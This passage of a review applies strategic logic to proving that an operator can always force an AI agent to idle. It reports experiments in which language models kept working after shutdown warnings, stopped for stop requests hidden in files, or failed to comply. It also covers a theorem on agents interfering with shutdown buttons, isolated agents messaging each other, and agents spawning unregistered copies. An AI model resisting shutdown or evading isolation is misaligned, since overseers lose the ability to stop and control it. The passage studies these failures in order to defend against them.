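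This procedure classifies one run at a time, so it cannot rule out unrecorded bad runs. An engineer with a model of the system could instead check ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(¬damage U recovered), where "damage" covers both tanks. The drone formula has the same form.

*Enabling FDIR design through diagnosability and recoverability analysis* outlines doctoral research on detecting, isolating and recovering from spacecraft faults. It describes graphs of how faults spread and how long each step takes. Model checkers can validate or generate these graphs, which could help an engineer set the deadline in a safe-mode requirement. For example, if a fault damages the spacecraft after 20 seconds, the spacecraft must be able to enter safe mode in less than 20 seconds.

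### Finding a flaw and estimating how common it is

A single counterexample proves that a model has a flaw. Ezekiel and colleagues used counterexamples to find and correct bugs in their submarine model. Their tools could then inject the same faults into the corrected model and check the same specifications again. The bugs came from oversights in building the model, so they are not evidence that the submarine itself was faulty. If the real design had a flaw, the engineers would also have to change the vehicle and confirm that the corrected model describes it.

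A case study cannot show how often such flaws occur, because the researchers chose the submarine, the faults and the specifications for their relevance, not at random. If ten of the 85 specifications had failed, that would not mean that 12% of requirements for underwater vehicles fail, or that the submarine fails on 12% of its missions.

We found no published study that checks the exact guarantee that an AI agent in use can always reach a safe idle state. Our search for studies of spacecraft safe modes and of self-driving cars making emergency stops was incomplete, so relevant work may exist in those areas.

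## Learned agents and language-model agents: what tests and incidents show

Engineers wrote the submarine's control software by hand, so they could copy its rules into a model. Many newer agents choose their moves using a *language model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and nobody has a list of the rules it follows.

For such agents, it matters whether a claim is about ability or *disposition*, the tendency to choose some moves over others. The idle guarantee is only about ability, so it can hold for an agent that never stops. Conversely, an agent may try to stop whenever its operator asks and still hang because b and c block it.

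### Tests of whether language models stop

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen language models to solve a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned them that running it again would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

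OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions explained how to shut down, which was to run the command again. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from models that, in the terms used earlier, had a stopping strategy but did not know which one it was.

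Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. All three models date from 2025.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more varied work. They cut off recordings of agents partway through, added a request to stop and noted how the model under test responded. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents), with 50 tasks or sessions from each. Testing seven models with six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points per recording produced 63,000 responses.

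A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to see whether the trusted operator had sent it. Stopping was always available, so a concurrent game structure of this set-up would satisfy ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X idle at every point where a request arrives. The test therefore measures only whether a model chooses to comply. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

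Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of these failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the signature. On the other two collections, most failing models issued the next task command without refusing or postponing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

Biyani and colleagues also ran Terminal-Bench without the signature check. In another test, also without the check, they hid stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. Nobody with authority had sent these requests, so the agent should have carried on.

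| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

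Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed real requests but also stopped for most of the hidden ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B ignored every hidden request and nearly half of the real ones. A complete specification should therefore require that the operator can stop the agent and that an outside program b cannot. We can write the second requirement as ¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩F idle for states in which the agent is working. A signature gives the operator a move that b lacks.

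A perfect score is weak evidence against rare failures. Four of the models had no failures in 3,000 responses each on SWE-chat. If those responses were independent, a failure rate above about 0.1% would be unlikely. But they came from only 50 sessions, and responses within a session may be alike. In the worst case, each model has passed only 50 independent tests, which can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%.

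A designer who cannot rely on the agent's disposition can put the operator h inside the brackets and leave the agent outside:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F idle

The property to verify is that, from every reachable state, the operator can force the agent into an idle state whatever the agent does. This treats the agent as a possible opponent, so verification requires no evidence about what the agent prefers.

### What a strategic formula adds to an agent protocol

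Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model systems in which a *host agent* takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. They list 30 requirements in CTL and LTL, none of which uses a strategic operator. One is that every sub-task eventually ends:

AG(created → AF(completed ∨ error ∨ cancelled))

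A single tool that might never answer makes this formula false. Allegrini and colleagues deal with such tools through separate requirements that every call to another agent or tool eventually gets a response. An engineer who cannot count on that would want to know who can end a sub-task when the response never comes. If "ended" stands for any of the three final states, the strategic version is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(created → ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F ended).

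If a tool hangs and the user can cancel the sub-task, the strategic formula is true, but the CTL formula is false because the user might never cancel it. If the user cannot cancel the sub-task and nobody else ends it, both formulas are false. The CTL result is therefore the same whether or not the system has a working cancel button.

The strategic version also helps with circular delegation, which Allegrini and colleagues list as a danger. Agent A passes a task to agent B, B passes it back, and the loop never ends. The CTL formula fails on this run. An engineer can put A, B and the host inside the brackets in turn to find out which of them could break the loop.

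Two of the 30 requirements together restrict when a user can cancel a sub-task. One requires every sub-task being sent to another agent to eventually reach the state "in progress", and the other requires a cancelled sub-task to stay cancelled. If a user could cancel a sub-task while the host was sending it, that sub-task would never be in progress, which would break the first requirement. In a system that meets both requirements, nobody can cancel a sub-task while it is being sent, so a designer who wants an immediate stop command would have to change one of them.

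Allegrini and colleagues also require that it is "always possible" for the host to reply, but they write this as EF reply, which covers only the starting state. AG EF reply would cover every reachable state. A system that could reply at the start but later got permanently stuck would still satisfy EF reply. Specialists can make this kind of mistake too, and the model checker will not report it because the formula is well formed.

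### Translating requirements from English

Language models can now translate English sentences into strategic formulas. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,100 sentences with ATL or ATL\* formulas written by specialists, 218 of which were kept for the final test. The most accurate system, GPT-5.4 with a few worked examples in its prompt, translated 85.6% correctly. A much smaller model trained on the benchmark reached 84.4%, a difference well within the sampling error of about six percentage points.

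So roughly one translation in seven was wrong. Accuracy fell to 68% and 63% on the 31 sentences with two possible readings, where a system had to give both. For example, the benchmark sentence "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it as a team. Under the team reading, a stopping requirement could hold even when a blocking coalition exists. In the three-state example, a and b can together bring a to rest, but a cannot do it alone.

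Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to VITAMIN, whose parser rejects formulas with faulty syntax. It cannot reject a correct formula for the wrong requirement. Suppose an engineer enters "the agent can always reach an idle state", and the three-state example starts in I. All of these formulas are well formed:

| Formula | Verdict in I |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle | true |
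| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a, b, c⟩⟩F idle | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle | false |

Only the last formula expresses the idle guarantee. Each of the others would hold in a system where b and c can block the agent. People usually recheck a wrong formula when it fails, but may not notice the error when it passes. An engineer can catch many such errors by first checking the formula on a few tiny models whose correct verdicts are known, as in this table.

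The accuracy figures depend on a language model that judged whether each translation kept the intended meaning. This model agreed with human experts on 81.8% of 598 translations, which were chosen to include many on which the candidate judges disagreed. As a judge, GPT-5.4, the best translator, agreed with the experts only 56.9% of the time, mainly because it rejected harmless changes in the names of facts. The test sentences also came from researchers rather than from industrial requirements, which may be longer and less clear.

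### Letting a language model propose the strategy

A wrong answer from a language model does less harm when a program can check it. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, apply this idea to natural strategies, the ordered lists of condition-action rules. Their tool works as follows:

1. The language model Qwen3-32B reads the concurrent game structure and the formula, and proposes a list of rules for each member of the coalition.
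2. VITAMIN checks whether the rules guarantee the goal and stay within the complexity limit.
3. If they fail, the tool may send VITAMIN's diagnosis back to the language model for another attempt.

In a test of a language model, the outcome was correct on 92% of 1,411 problems. The model proposed a strategy that failed the check in 41 cases, and produced no usable strategy in 72 cases where one might have existed. The 92% excludes another 51 problems where the model's output was cut short or unreadable. Counting them as failures would lower the figure to about 89%.

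None of the 41 bad strategies could produce a false guarantee, because the tool accepts only strategies that VITAMIN has certified. A negative outcome is conclusive only if an ordinary ATL check, which allows unrestricted strategies, also fails. Otherwise the language model may have missed a strategy that exists.

The tool handled a model with 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds, while an older tool that tries strategies exhaustively ran out of time at 14 states and three agents. But on six states, the older tool took under a second and the new one took about 70 seconds. For an agent that sees everything and may use any strategy, the backward search finds a stopping strategy in linear time, so a language model adds nothing. It may help when the agent sees only part of the state, because a uniform strategy is slow to find but fast to check.

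Aruta and colleagues' method certifies the list of rules, not the language model that wrote it. A designer can turn the certified rules into ordinary code that runs when a stop command arrives. If a language model instead chose each move as it went, it might not follow the rules.

### Agents that contain neural networks

Some neural networks are small enough to check directly. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2020) studied agents that perceive the world through a neural network and choose their moves by conventional rules. They expressed properties in a version of ATL that looks a limited number of steps ahead, translated these into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used a solver to look for violations.

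The translation works because a common type of artificial neuron outputs max(0, x), which is a straight line on each side of zero. In the solver, one yes-or-no variable per neuron records which side x is on. Suppose a vehicle's network is a single neuron, max(0, 2s − 1), where s is a danger reading between 0 and 1. The vehicle brakes if the output is at least 0.5, so it brakes when s is at least 0.75. The designers require it to brake whenever the true danger is at least 0.8.

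If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the solver finds a violation. A true danger of 0.8 can produce a reading of 0.7, so the neuron outputs 0.4 and the vehicle drives on. If the error never exceeds 0.05, no violation exists, and this holds for every possible reading, not just a sample.

Each neuron can double the number of cases, and each further step adds another copy of the network. The approach is therefore much better suited to a small network that reads a sensor than to a language model with billions of parameters. Later work on language-model agents has mostly moved the analysis outside the network. For instance, Allegrini and colleagues include a language model in their host agent but describe only its inputs and outputs.

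### Checking the system while it runs

A monitor can check messages or moves as they occur, without a model of how the agent makes its decisions. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) use a program to check each message between negotiating agents against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. This reduced the variation in outcomes for both language models they tested. They describe the program as much lighter than full model checking, because it examines individual messages rather than everything the system could do.

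Such a program cannot observe a strategic ability. A log records the moves agents made, whereas ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle also depends on moves they could have made. To monitor an ability, an engineer has to combine a model checker with observation of the current state:

1. Before the system runs, the model checker finds all states that satisfy ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle, where a can preserve its ability to stop.
2. Before each move by a, the monitor looks up the current state.
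3. It blocks the move if some response by the other agents could lead out of that set.

In the earlier data-transfer example, this monitor would allow the slow transfer and block the fast one, because after the fast one b decides whether a may disconnect. In the original three-state example, the monitor would be useless because the set contains only I, so the agent could never resume work. In the repaired version, where a can abort while waiting for a lock, the set contains all three states, so the monitor blocks nothing.

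Albayaydh and Zhao also tested whether a mathematical guarantee carries over to the behaviour of language models. They used a sealed-bid auction in which every bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. One language model did so in all 30 trials, while the other bid close to the true value but matched it exactly only 3.3% of the time. The theorem is still correct, but it describes the best strategy, not what a particular bidder will choose. Similarly, a proof that an agent can always reach a safe idle state does not show that the agent will choose to do so.

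### Theorems about agents that accept shutdown

Other researchers try to prove results about an agent's disposition itself. They call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem, which Thorstad restates, shows why a capable agent might not be corrigible. The agent in the theorem can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely to be pressed. Under six assumptions about its preferences, it will choose to make shutdown less likely if it expects a better outcome from carrying on. One assumption is that the agent is not averse to interfering with the button, apart from any effect this has on the outcome. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption.

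In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs preferences under which the agent accepts shutdown. The agent scores each choice on five scales. In decreasing order of weight, they are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The gaps between weights have to be wide enough that no gain on the lower scales can make up for a failure to defer.

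For example, suppose the weights are 14, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 for deference and acting without it scores −1, so acting without approval loses 14 × 2 = 28 points. It could gain at most 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26 points on the other four scales, so an agent that maximises its total score will wait. Nayebi proves that in a game with one decision, every optimal agent with suitable weights defers, leaves the switch usable and tells the truth.

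Real agents learn their scores imperfectly, so he also bounds the probability of a failure. For one decision, the bound grows in proportion to the error in the learned scores. For many decisions, it holds only if the safety margins between the weights exceed a quantity that depends on the *discount factor*, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. As printed, this condition can be met only if the discount factor is below 1/9, because the smallest margin is always less than a quarter of the sum of the weights. An agent with a discount factor that low hardly plans ahead. Even at a discount factor of 0.05, the bound for five decisions multiplies the total error by about 168,000 and a further factor that depends on the margins. The bound therefore offers little assurance about an agent that works for hours.

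Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program P, he describes an agent that idles while P runs and does something forbidden if P halts. An algorithm that could always recognise dangerous agents could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

A program can always check the idle guarantee on a finite model if agents see the full state. Nayebi's result does not apply to this case because its agents may be any program, with unlimited memory. A separate result shows that ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable, even though the model is finite, when strategies can use unlimited memory.

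He says engineers can live with the limit by restricting the kinds of agent they allow, accepting statistical evidence, or relying on layers of detection and response. He considers restrictions unlikely in practice and proposes checking only a limited number of steps, which he proves a randomised algorithm can do in polynomial time. A clean result from sampled runs does not prove that the agent never fails. If it misbehaves in one run in a million, there is a 99% chance that a test of 10,000 runs will find no failures.

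### What the model leaves out

A proof about a model covers only the moves and channels in that model. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Some guarantees still hold when agents turn out to have an unexpected communication channel. Suppose an engineer has proved ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F idle under the standard semantics, and then discovers that b and c have been exchanging messages. If the messages only help b and c coordinate moves already in the model, the proof still holds, because it covers every combination of their moves. The proof fails if it relied on limits to what b and c could see or remember, if it assumed that b follows a known strategy, or if the channel gives them a new move, such as taking a lock they could not take in the model.

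A sceptic may argue that no model of a language-model agent can be faithful. The agent's internal state consists of billions of numbers, its moves include any text it can write, and rewording a request can change what it does. Biyani and colleagues' results support this, since Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time in one setting and 11.7% in another. A proof based on rules that an engineer drew up for the agent from the first setting might not hold in the second. The agent may also use tools and websites that change after the engineer finishes the model.

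This is a good reason not to model the agent's reasoning, and a strategic logic doesn't require it. The engineer can instead model the permissions and protocol around the agent and let the agent choose any permitted move at any time. The requirement is then the operator's version of the guarantee, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F idle. A positive result holds whether the agent is helpful, confused or resistant to shutdown, so it doesn't matter that nobody can predict which it will be.

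Suppose an agent may start copies of itself, and the operator can end every process listed on a register. If "idle" means that the agent and all its copies have stopped, then whether the agent can always reach idle depends on who may start a copy.

| Rule for starting copies | What happens if a starts a copy just as h stops it | Can h always force idleness? |
|---|---|---|
| a may start copies freely, and they do not appear on the register | the copy keeps running | no |
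| a copy starts only with h's approval and goes on the register | no copy starts | yes |

The model needs only a few states and does not represent why the agent might want a copy. If the check fails, the engineer can change a permission, which is easier than changing the agent's disposition.

The sceptic can reply that the permissions in the model may not match those in force. This problem is smaller than the original one, because a register and an approval rule are ordinary software that engineers can inspect and test. It still matters, since the isolation in METR's case was also supposed to be in force. The model also has to include everything the permitted moves can do. If the agent is allowed to send email, it may be able to persuade someone outside the system to start a copy of it.

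The distinction between ability and disposition also applies to the operator. The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F idle means that the operator can stop the agent, not that the operator will notice a problem in time or decide to act. It remains true even if the agent persuades the operator to let it continue.
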